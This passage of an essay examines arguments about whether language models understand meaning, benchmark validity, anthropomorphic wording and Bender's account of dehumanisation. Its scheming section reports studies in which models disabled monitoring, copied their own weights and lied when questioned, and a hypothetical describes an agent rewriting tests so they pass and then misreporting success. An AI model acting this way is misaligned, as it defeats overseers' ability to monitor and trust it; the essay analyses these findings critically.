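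The argument behind the story depends on a few definitions. *Form* is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across, then meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), a subset of *E* × *I*. To understand an expression *e* in its context is to work out the *i* that the speaker had in mind. From there the argument runs:

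1. Meaning links expressions to intents, and intents lie outside language.
2. A system trained only on text encounters expressions and never encounters intents.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things match up by observing only one of them.
4. So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, and can't understand.

The bear example adds the prediction that harder questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was, as Guerzhoy (2024) puts it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. This prediction needs separate support, because steps 1 to 4 could all be true of an octopus that never got caught.

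### Replies to the octopus

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the first step settles the question by definition, so someone who defines meaning differently will reach a different conclusion. It adds that the octopus is no better as a test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages.

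Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, defines a word's meaning differently, as "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears". The octopus has been listening to words in context, so by this definition it has access to meaning. But when Weil asked Manning how he would define meaning itself, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

The third step has a more serious weakness, because text carries information about the world. People write that bears climb trees because bears do climb trees, so the patterns in what people write about bears partly depend on the animals. Similarly, a program given only a table of distances between towns can draw an accurate map of them, though the map may be rotated or mirrored. It has recovered a fact about geography from the distances alone. The program still doesn't know what a town is, so part of Bender's objection stands.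 She accepts in her slides that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, but she considers this nothing like understanding.

This also makes the octopus a poor stand-in for a modern model. It has listened to two people chatting, whereas a language model has processed a vast amount of writing, including advice on what to do about bears. Current chatbots can give usable answers to A's question. A would be better off with the chatbot than with the octopus, even if, as Bender and Koller could say, the chatbot is only rearranging what people wrote.

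The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas offered another reply, which Bender reports and rejects. He cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender finds the comparison demeaning to disabled people. It is also a weak argument about text, because Keller could touch things and had a teacher who spelled words into her hand.

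The second step is true of fewer systems than it was in 2020. Bender and Koller wrote about training on form alone, but companies now also train models on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of using tools. A captioned photograph connects words to something other than text. When someone asks for a recipe and marks which of two replies they wanted, the rating is evidence about their intent, which, according to the second step, the system never gets. When an agent writes a program and runs it, the result shows whether the program works, regardless of what people have written about similar programs.

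Light reaches the human brain as nerve signals, and nobody thinks this cuts people off from the world, so it is a weak defense of the octopus argument to say that a photograph reaches the model as bytes, which are only more form. Bender's account of how children learn is a better defense. Her slides cite research showing that babies don't learn a language well enough from television or radio. They learn it with someone who is attending to the same thing as they are and knows it. A stranger choosing between two replies is a poor substitute for that, but it does give the model some contact with what people mean, and the way babies learn may not be the only way to learn.

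### What "stochastic parrot" asserts

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and Gebru's 2021 paper, describes a language model as stitching together pieces of language "haphazardly", using "probabilistic information about how they combine", and "without any reference to meaning". The phrase about probabilistic information is a reasonable description of how a model chooses its next word. The claim about meaning repeats the conclusion of the octopus argument, so it is only as strong as that argument. "Haphazardly" suggests that sensible output comes about by luck, which one can doubt while accepting the description of the mechanism.

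Weil describes the paper as a synthesis of existing criticism. Most of it concerns problems other than whether models understand language, and much of it would matter just as much if they did. The paper discusses who suffers the environmental damage from ever larger models, and who can take part in research when a single model costs so much to train. It warns that companies were collecting more text than anyone could document or check, full of prejudices that the models would reproduce. It also warns that fluent text misleads people, who can't help looking for sense in what they read.

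When people ask Bender how it feels that her predictions have come true, she replies, "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" Her slides also list what the authors missed, including the exploitative labour behind the systems and how enthusiastic the public would be about synthetic text. They didn't foresee that companies would offer a language model as a machine for everything, either.

### Which humans, on which tasks

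"Human level" raises the same difficulties on a larger scale. A chess program became champion by beating Garry Kasparov, the best player available, while DeBERTa was called "superhuman" for narrowly outscoring the majority vote of some crowdworkers. In the body of its own post, Microsoft applied a stricter standard than in the headline, noting that people can combine what they have learned from different tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration, and that DeBERTa still had to learn to do this.

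OpenAI's charter uses another standard, performance at paid work. A system that learned new tasks quickly but made too many mistakes for anyone to employ it could pass Microsoft's test and fail OpenAI's. A system could also meet OpenAI's standard by doing thousands of familiar jobs well, even if it were very bad at unfamiliar ones.

The choice of tasks alone can decide whether AI appears superhuman, and in 2023 test results could be used to support that claim or to deny it. Models led people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests (the eight main tasks plus two diagnostic ones). But Declerck and colleagues noted that year that systems answered only 54.2 per cent of the questions in a set of mathematical word problems, against 87 per cent for people. People were also ahead on every task in a benchmark that covered dozens of languages.

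Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent on a set-up that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

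OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), instead attributed the score to the software that surrounds a model during a test. Neither is quite fair. The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, because they all faced the same conditions, while the higher figure is better for predicting what a customer who uses OpenAI's software will get. People also do better at puzzles when they can take notes, and we usually still credit the person. But if the company may choose its model's equipment, it should report what equipment people had when it claims that the model matched them.

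ARC Prize sensibly declined to call Astra AGI based on either score. Even a perfect score would show only that the system can master unfamiliar puzzles of this type, not that it can do most intellectual tasks or most paid work. The result is still remarkable, because the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March.

### The critics' record in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the set came out in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared it saturated.

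The two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch corrected it in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Errors in the old version may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same error rate as the whole benchmark, more than half of its original problems were sound, and the best model in 2025 failed nearly all of those.

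In February, OpenAI published an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. The Decoder reported the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the leaked problems raised them, so nobody could tell from a score how good a model was at programming.

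These results count against the critics' predictions about what models can't do. The octopus's failure with the bear was supposed to show a limit that better statistics wouldn't remove, but newer models can manage far harder questions. The word "haphazardly" also fits poorly now, because a system that stitched words together at random wouldn't solve nearly all of a set of research-level problems. Wang and colleagues underestimated the models too. They expected the gaps on SuperGLUE to be "challenging to close", but two companies closed the overall gap in under two years.

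No test score could refute the claim that such systems don't grasp meaning. On Bender and Koller's definition, a program trained only on text would fail to understand mathematics however many theorems it proved. But this also limits the claim's relevance to the wider argument. An employer deciding whether to replace translators wants to know how good the translations are, and an agent that breaks into a company's network does the same damage whether or not it has communicative intent.

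Bender and Raji's warnings about the validity of tests have held up best. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified because it didn't measure what people took it to measure. Raji and colleagues had made the same complaint about other benchmarks five years earlier. Astra's two scores show how much results can still depend on the set-up. But a bad test is also unreliable when a model fails it. Anyone who took the 0.5 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3 in March as proof that language models can't cope with unfamiliar problems made the same mistake as Neowin's headline writer, as became clear only six months later.

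## Describing software in the language of minds

Few people read benchmark papers. Most instead read that a chatbot "learned" to write from the internet, "hallucinated" a court case or "wanted" to help, and lately that AI agents "scheme". Bender and other critics object that these words assume conclusions nobody has shown, and that they shift responsibility from the companies that build and use software to the software itself. The objection about accuracy is often justified. Experiments so far give much less support to the objection about responsibility, though it sounds just as plausible.

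### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post about his complaint, includes his examples "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A computer carries out the same instructions whatever they are called, so the name shows only what the programmer hoped the code would do.

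Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott's remedy, which is that the programmer should rename the code "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding. Until he can, he is "merely begging the question". McDermott accepted the word "understand" as long as whoever uses it can prove that it fits.

Bender and Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, go further and deny that a chatbot answers questions, makes mistakes or tells anyone anything. In their view, asking, telling and lying all require an ability to understand and an intention to communicate. This is the octopus argument applied to vocabulary, so it has the same weaknesses. Ordinary usage is also looser than they allow. People say that a clock tells the time or that a faulty petrol gauge lies without concluding that the gauge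 has intentions.

Chatbots are a harder case than gauges because people disagree about what lies behind their fluent prose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, cites research in which many users credited language models with some degree of consciousness, and this tendency increased with use. A figure of speech that is harmless when applied to a clock could therefore reinforce a mistake that many chatbot users already make.

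"Hallucination" is the critics' best example. In people, it means perceiving something that isn't there. A chatbot that invents a court case need not have perceived anything, and the word suggests that the system normally tracks the facts and has briefly failed to. Freire and colleagues list several proposed replacements, but "confabulation" also comes from psychology, and "bullshit", which philosophers use for talk produced without concern for its truth, also describes a speaker's attitude. "False output" is less vivid but assumes less about the system that produced it.

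### Kinds of human-like wording

Inie, Bender and Peter Zukerman sorted the wording in scientific papers, news articles and company blog posts into eight kinds. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’*, summarises their scheme and many of the replacements they suggest:

| What the wording implies | Example | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | "speech recognition" | "automatic transcription" |
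| Results of thinking | "the model shows bias" | "the model reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "struggling", "caring" | None: avoid it |
| Communication | "prompt", "answer" | "text input", "output" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| A human role | "tutor", "assistant" | Treat the system as a tool |
| Personhood, through names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
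| A living body | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

Some of these replacements are clearly better. "Automatic transcription" describes what a customer gets, and "the students used ChatGPT" gives the students the credit and the blame. The last replacement is worse by the critics' own standard, because it removes the image of a hungry machine but leaves out who used the data. "The company used people's writing to set the model's weights" would be just as accurate and would identify who used it.

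Bender and Inie's most practical advice is to ask what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", which means considering who is using it and for what purpose. They followed up in June with a guide to wording in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter that Bender and Hanna write with Decca Muldowney.

Chatbots themselves produce human-like language, which careful journalists can't do much about. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 395 examples from 50 sources to identify 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human, including claims to emotions, opinions, relationships, privacy and a body. Google's Gemini produced the sentence "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), and Meta's chatbot offered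 someone an air conditioner "that I never ended up using".

Companies could train their systems to stop talking about pizza, but other cases are harder to decide. DeVrio and colleagues count "I don't know" and "maybe" among the human-like expressions because they suggest that a system can judge its own limits. But those phrases may stop someone from relying on a wrong answer, so a chatbot that never expressed doubt would sound less like a person but could be more dangerous to use.

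### Who gets the blame

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy document blurs responsibility, because it combines a program producing an output with an official deciding to act on it. People also chose the training data, the objective and the threshold at which the program raises an alarm. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) add that treating these systems as people lets large technology companies control the discussion of how to regulate them.

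The danger is real enough that a company has in effect tried this defence in court. Air Canada refused to honour what its website's chatbot had told a grieving customer in 2022 about discounted fares. The Canadian tribunal that decided the case in 2024 understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this argument remarkable, rejected it without difficulty and made the airline pay.

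Describing software in mental terms doesn't have to excuse anyone. People say that a dog wants things, and still make its owner pay when it bites someone. If an AI agent pursues goals its maker didn't intend, that seems a reason to hold the maker to a higher standard. The wording that best hides responsibility often doesn't mention a mind. "The claim was denied," for example, leaves out the insurance company that denied it.

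### Whether wording changes readers' minds

Bender and Inie write that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust", but don't mention there that their own earlier experiment found no overall effect on trust. For that experiment, reported in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues recruited 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two kinds of drone, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. For each pair, participants saw one product, selected at random, described in human-like language and the other described plainly, and chose which they would rather trust.

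When people imagined using the products themselves, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the plain one 2,441 times (49 per cent), a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.14). The result was nearly the same when they judged which product would work better for users in general.

Results did vary by product. In the first of the two studies, participants chose a financial product called IntelliTrade 71 times with its human-like description and 40 times with the plain one. For drones, they preferred the plain description, but this preference disappeared when the researchers rewrote the descriptions using another kind of human-like wording. With so many products and comparisons, a few such differences would occur by chance. The preference for human-like descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants seems a little more reliable because it appeared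 in both studies.

The plain descriptions also misled some people. One participant read that an email assistant used "automatic pattern matching" and trusted it with personal data "more than any AI", although the assistant was AI. Another favoured a legal product because they thought it didn't use neural networks, when the description had only left out the term. Inie and colleagues report this as a significant risk of their own recommendation.

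A forced choice between two products can't show whether the wording raises trust in both. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a different design that also tested responsibility. Their 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version with human-like wording and others a version without it. For example, one human-like passage stated that nobody fully understands how models "think", which the plain version replaced with "the mechanisms behind them".

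Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means the data are ten times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can give evidence that an effect is absent or small. Across both technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result for the other, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

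The 12 included how participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself for blame when something went wrong. This is a fair test of the critics' claim because the plain text on recommendation systems removed the mental words and also put the companies back in, with phrases such as "companies use them to strongly influence what you buy". Readers of that version were no more inclined to blame the developer. For language models alone, the results on blaming the user and the AI were inconclusive, so a modest effect there remains possible.

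A fifth group of 97 people did change their views after reading articles warning of catastrophe. They rated AI's effect on society as worse (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). They may also have begun to write about chatbots in more human-like terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for that strong, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.7, and elsewhere they call one of 2.9 weak.

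Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single session can't measure the effect of years of headlines. Participants had presumably heard AI described as thinking long before the study, and a few plainly worded pages might not undo that. However, Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that presenting an AI system as an agent or as an instrument did change how people divided responsibility between it and its creators. Perhaps wording matters more in an account of the accident itself than in background reading. Nobody seems to have settled this, though it would be inexpensive to test.

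Freire and colleagues nevertheless write that language has "a powerful influence" on how we think about AI, but the studies of trust they review don't establish that. In one, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice. The researchers didn't manipulate those beliefs, though, so people may have credited it with intelligence because they found its advice good. In another, by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Faulty advice made them less accurate than having no assistant, and consulting it raised their confidence even when its advice was wrong. That is good evidence of over-reliance, but Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like features caused it.

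An editor still has reason enough to cut an inaccurate verb, even if it wouldn't change any reader's mind. But critics who promise that better wording will make the public less trusting or companies more accountable are predicting effects that their own side's best experiment didn't find.

### The case for mental words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic defence of talking this way. When you play chess against a computer, predicting its next move from the state of its circuits is impractical. But if you assume that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" your bishop is threatening her, you can make a good guess in seconds. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

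Freire and colleagues present the stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the machine is really like. Dennett himself went further in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Few critics of AI hype would accept that, but they can still use the strategy to predict what a machine will do.

Many alignment researchers define mental terms by what a system does. In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome other than the truth. They say that a system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. A "goal" can similarly mean an outcome that a system keeps reaching by different routes when something blocks the first one. In this sense, a chess program has a goal because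 it changes its plan after losing a bishop and still heads for checkmate, while a wind-up toy that keeps pushing at a wall does not.

This difference matters to anyone who has to contain an agent. If an agent pursues an outcome, it will look for another route when one is blocked, and the people investigating the break-ins of summer 2026 needed to know which routes to check. They couldn't have learned that from a description of the software as a text predictor, however accurate.

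Some mental terms may pass McDermott's test. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that record. The result would still stand if the record were called "G0034". Such a record is some distance from human belief, but the experiment provides evidence for saying that the model represents the board.

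People adopt the intentional stance far too readily. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and other simple shapes described a drama of pursuit and fear. That a mental description fits behaviour after the event is therefore weak evidence for it. The description should predict something in advance, and do so better than a more mundane explanation would.

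### The dispute over "scheming"

Alignment researchers say an AI system is *scheming* when it covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave several leading models a goal and put them in simulated workplaces where hiding something would help them achieve it. Some tried to switch off the monitoring or copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. OpenAI's o1 usually kept up the deception when questioned afterwards.

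The sharpest criticism of this research came from people who take the danger seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute, compares the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a new word, but she could just as well have been signing about the water and then about the bird. When Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teacher had just signed.

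Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of AI scheming as in ape-language research. They say researchers attribute human traits too freely, lean on striking anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. A single transcript in which a model "plots" is like the anecdote about Washoe, the chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. It lacks a comparison, such as how often the model does the same thing when it has nothing to gain. They call for better experiments and don't claim that the danger is imaginary.

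The models' written reasoning is a particular problem because researchers quote it as evidence of intent. Developers call it a "chain of thought". Kambhampati and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, prefer "intermediate computations" because the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. They are right about the name, but a written plan can still be useful evidence. If a model writes that it will disable the monitoring and then does so, someone who read the plan in time could have stopped it, even if the plan didn't accurately describe the underlying computation.

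A rival explanation is that the model is playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues suggest understanding a chatbot's dialogue as role-play, and the training text presumably includes plenty of stories about machines that turn on their makers. This explanation can be tested by putting the model in dull, realistic scenarios that don't resemble those stories. The behaviour should fade if the model is following a familiar story, and if it persists, "goal" becomes the better description. Even a model that is only role-playing can do real harm, for example by breaking into a real network while playing a burglar.

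### One action in three vocabularies

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to repair a program and make all its automatic tests pass. The agent fails to repair it, rewrites the tests so that anything passes, and reports that the program works. Here are three ways to describe what happened:

1. **Mental:** The agent wanted to look successful, so it cheated and lied about it.
2. **Functional:** When the agent can't make the tests pass by repairing the program, it changes the tests and leaves this out of its report.
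3. **Mechanical:** The model generated text that other software ran as a command, which overwrote the test file, and then generated a report.

The mental sentence implies the most predictions. Someone who believes it will expect the agent to find another trick if the engineer locks the test file, and to hide what it did more carefully when it expects an inspection. These predictions are worth testing, but the wording treats them as already known. It also suggests that the agent cares about its reputation, and a single incident is no evidence of that.

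The engineer can test every part of the functional sentence, though it gives her little idea how the agent will behave on a different job. She can run the task a hundred times, lock the file in half of the runs and count the outcomes. She can also tell the agent in some runs that it may change the tests. If it mentions the changes when she allows them and omits them when she doesn't, "deception" in Park and colleagues' sense starts to look justified. If it omits them about equally often in both cases, she has an agent that writes poor reports.

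The mechanical sentence is indisputable, and it helps the engineer find the command she should have blocked. But it would be just as true if the agent had overwritten the file by accident or at her request. It leaves out the pattern that makes the incident worrying, and a company embarrassed by its product might well prefer it for that reason.

All three sentences leave out the people who gave the agent permission to edit the tests meant to check its work, and those who accepted its report without verifying it. A manager deciding what to change needs to know this first, and can add it to any of the three.

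## Dehumanisation: the definition and its six forms

In a 1985 talk, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained about language that makes software sound human and language that makes people sound like software. He thought articles he had read on computer-assisted learning reduced education to "the building up of conditional reflexes", as if pupils were Pavlov's dogs. Bender quotes the passage to support a much broader charge, that the people who research, build and sell AI dehumanise others in six ways.

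### A definition in three parts

Bender (2024) uses "dehumanisation" for three different things:

1. A state of mind in which someone fails to perceive another person as fully human.
2. Acts that express this state of mind, or that otherwise imply that someone is not fully human.
3. What people go through when others act this way towards them, or deny their experience or their rights.

In the slides for a lecture in February 2026, Bender also says that being "fully human" means having every human right, having an inner life and a point of view as much as anyone else does, and being "welcomed and known as one's full self". The last condition is strict. A bank clerk who serves a customer politely without knowing her full self hardly dehumanises her.

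The core of the definition comes from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who wrote in 2021 that dehumanisation happens when people "are depicted, regarded, or treated as not human or less human". She calls this a thin notion and starts from it because scholars agree on little else, and disagree even about which of the usual examples count.

Bender's other source is Alexander Weheliye, a scholar of Black studies, who argued in 2014 that racialisation is a set of political relations that sort people into "full humans, not-quite-humans, and nonhumans". On this account, a society can rank people even if no individual feels contempt for them. That helps explain why Bender looks for dehumanisation in datasets and software as well as in insults.

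### The six forms

The *computational metaphor* treats the brain as a computer, or the computer as a brain. Bender's account of it relies on *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021), an essay by the neuroscientists Baria and Cross. They point out that "computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, and that people now use the metaphor in both directions without noticing. We say that a laptop is sleeping and that a colleague lacks the bandwidth for another meeting. Baria and Cross think the metaphor makes the human mind look simpler than it is and leads people to credit computers with wisdom they don't have.

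*Digital physiognomy* revives the pseudoscience of reading character from faces. Software sorts people by their photographs or voices, and its makers claim it can predict criminality, sexual orientation, political leanings or employability. Bender objects that this turns identities and feelings into categories that an outsider can read from outward signs. Baria and Cross cite a BBC report about Uyghurs living under emotion-detection software, who felt they had "nowhere to hide". Software that labels a man's face as fearful doesn't identify the cause of his fear, which in that situation might be the software itself.

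*Ground lies* is a pun on "ground truth", the developers' term for data they accept as correct. Baria and Cross give the example of predictive policing, in which the police use software trained on past arrests to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police send 20 officers to one and 10 to the other, and each officer makes 10 arrests a year. The software then has records of 200 arrests in one district and 100 in the other. If the police assign officers in proportion to arrests, the split stays at two to one. If they concentrate on the district with more arrests, the gap grows. The software can't show that the districts have equal crime, because its data record what the police did, not how much crime there was. Residents may know that the districts are alike, but nobody has added their knowledge to the data.

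*Irrelationality* is Bender's word for cutting decisions off from the relationships and circumstances of the people they affect. In 2020, administrators at Stanford's medical centre got access to Covid vaccines ahead of front-line staff. When the staff protested, the administrators blamed an "algorithm". Baria and Cross report that the algorithm was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people, but the protesters chanted abuse at it rather than at the administrators. Bender quotes the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib, who thinks the worst damage occurs when a system denies people the standing to complain about its errors. The Stanford case fits that description, though it shows that an institution can do this without any AI.

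*Ghost work* is the hidden human labour behind AI systems. Bender objects to how crowdwork platforms present the people who do it. A customer sees a worker's ID number and can replace one worker with another, much as a programmer swaps components.

The last form is the presentation of intelligence as white, for which Bender draws on a 2020 paper by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. Manufacturers often give robots white casings, and designers of humanoid robots tend to give them features that people perceive as racially white. Most chatbots and voice assistants also "talk white". Cave and Dihal suggest two causes: a disproportionately white workforce, and a culture that already associates intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. White plastic alone is weak evidence, since manufacturers also use it for fridges. The voices are better evidence, because Siri, which Apple released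 in 2011, had no African American voices until 2021.

Bender developed the 2024 paper from a keynote to cognitive scientists in July 2022, and the definition and six forms were unchanged when she spoke at the University of Washington on 10 February 2026. One of the lecture's new examples was OpenAI's boast that it consulted 260 physicians on ChatGPT Health and that they annotated 600,000 of the model's outputs, or about 2,300 each. Bender remarked that technology companies hide the people who do this work except when they can benefit from a profession's prestige.

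She also used the idea of "sealed knowledges" from a 2025 paper by Lindemann. A chatbot that replaces a search engine gives an answer without showing where it came from, so the user has less chance to compare sources or find out who is speaking.

Most of the other new material was advice to scholars in the humanities. Bender urged them to resist the "logic of domains", in which computer science counts as general knowledge and a historian is merely a "domain expert" whose objections sound like an attempt to save her job.

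### From a metaphor to a ranking

The argument that connects the computational metaphor to dehumanisation runs roughly like this:

1. People who describe minds as computers credit machines with too much and human beings with too little.
2. They therefore come to rank people by the traits that machines display, such as calculation and unemotional reasoning.
3. Such a ranking treats the people at the bottom of it as less than fully human.

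Whether the metaphor overstates what machines are depends on what they understand, which is still disputed. Baria and Cross support the claim that it understates what people are by quoting a 1984 warning from MacCormac. If we say that computers and people both have beliefs, we may start to think that a human belief is only a disposition to act in some way, because a computer's "belief" is only that.

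On ranking, Bender writes in the abstract of her lecture that the metaphor "valorizes one kind of cognitive activity" and devalues much of the rest of human experience. Baria and Cross mention schools, where people assume that anyone good at mathematics has a superior intellect, and those who struggle learn to avoid the subject. People also judge intelligence by fluency. According to the newsletter essay *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence*, they have for thousands of years treated anyone who struggles with the usual form of language as simple-minded or worse, and they now mistake chatbots' fluency for intelligence.

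Benchmarks could reinforce this. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, argue that what test designers count as common sense might not apply to disabled people. If the official answers assume a body or a way of thinking that a disabled woman doesn't have, a program could score higher than her on "common sense" even though she manages her own life perfectly well.

All this is decent evidence that people rank one another by such traits, but much weaker evidence that the computational metaphor makes them do it. Teachers admired quick calculation long before computers were common.

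The step from ranking to dehumanisation also has a gap. A school that gives marks for mathematics ranks its pupils, and nobody thinks this denies the weakest ones their humanity. The argument needs a further premise, that a person's worth depends on her place in the ranking. Baria and Cross draw this premise from history, in which people have justified subjugating women and other races by calling them less rational. But then the belief about worth causes most of the harm, because it can lead people to look down on others without any mention of computers, and people who reject it can call the brain a computer without looking down on anyone. The metaphor may still make the belief more respectable, since a computer appears to be the perfect example of reason without emotion.

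### Helen Keller and the chatbot

Bender's most serious accusation against a named person concerns Agüera y Arcas's comparison of language models with Deafblind people. He made the comparison in a December 2021 blog post, *Do large language models understand us?*, under the heading "Modality chauvinism", by which he meant the assumption that a concept is real only if it comes through a particular sense.

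Agüera y Arcas begins with Daniel Kish, a blind man who finds his way by clicking his tongue and listening to the echoes, and describes the result as a kind of vision. He then turns to Helen Keller's account of colours. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek, and she knew two reds, one of warm blood and one of hell. Keller couldn't see colours, so she must have built these associations through language and her other senses. Agüera y Arcas says her account "should give pause" to anyone sure that LaMDA, Google's chatbot at the time, couldn't understand redness.

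Bender replies that he can't show that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do. She thinks he therefore ends up demeaning blind and Deafblind people by likening them, specifically because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human.

This is an unconvincing account of the Keller passage. The argument works only if Keller had a rich understanding of colour, so Agüera y Arcas starts from her full humanity and argues that the software is more like her than we might think. He may well credit the software with too much, but he doesn't diminish Keller, and he certainly doesn't rank her below people who can see. He even says that most of us miss nuances that Keller caught, because we lack the words for them.

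An earlier passage in the same post fits Bender's charge much better. To explain how LaMDA could name a favourite island, Agüera y Arcas asks readers to imagine someone well-read who is deaf and blind, can't touch, taste or smell, has lost all connection with their own body, and can neither form nor recall memories of their life. "Like LaMDA", this person would have to make up an answer. He adds each disability because it makes a human being more like the software. Elsewhere in the post he says the model has no experience of its own. He doesn't say this of the imagined person, but a reader could easily infer it.

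The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022), keeps Keller's colours but leaves out Kish, the heading and the imagined person at the corresponding points. Agüera y Arcas may have had second thoughts, or he may just have needed to cut the text. Bender thinks people still make the underlying argument, and her 2026 slides cite a comment by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that month as a new example.

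A comparison can also hurt people whatever its logic, and Bender's definition covers that harm too. A Deafblind reader might reasonably find it humiliating that Keller's words are used to defend a product. Only Deafblind readers can say whether they do, and researchers could ask them in focus groups. In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Dev and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its replies. The same method would work for what chatbot makers write.

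After looking at tweets about whether LaMDA was sentient, the anthropology blog CASTAC (2022) argues more broadly that debates over whether AI can be sentient, human or a person "necessarily exclude" marginalised people, and disabled people in particular. Many such debates probably do, because people use tests, such as fluent conversation, that some human beings would fail. But "necessarily" is too strong, because one can hold that every human being is a person, without any test, and still wonder whether a machine could be one.

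### Altman's parrot

On 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people make this comparison "ridiculously frequently". She said people want so badly to believe that language models are intelligent that they are willing to devalue themselves to match what the models can do.

If Altman used the phrase in the parrots paper's sense, he was saying that neither he nor any of his readers ever means anything by what they say. That would deny them an inner life, which would count as dehumanisation under Bender's definition.

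Altman's tweet reads more naturally as a joke at the expense of the phrase "stochastic parrot". He obviously meant something by the tweet, so if he is a stochastic parrot, then stochastic parrots can mean things, and Bender's description of language models is less damaging than she thought. Saying that two things are alike can lower our view of one or raise our view of the other, and we can't tell from the sentence alone which the speaker intends.

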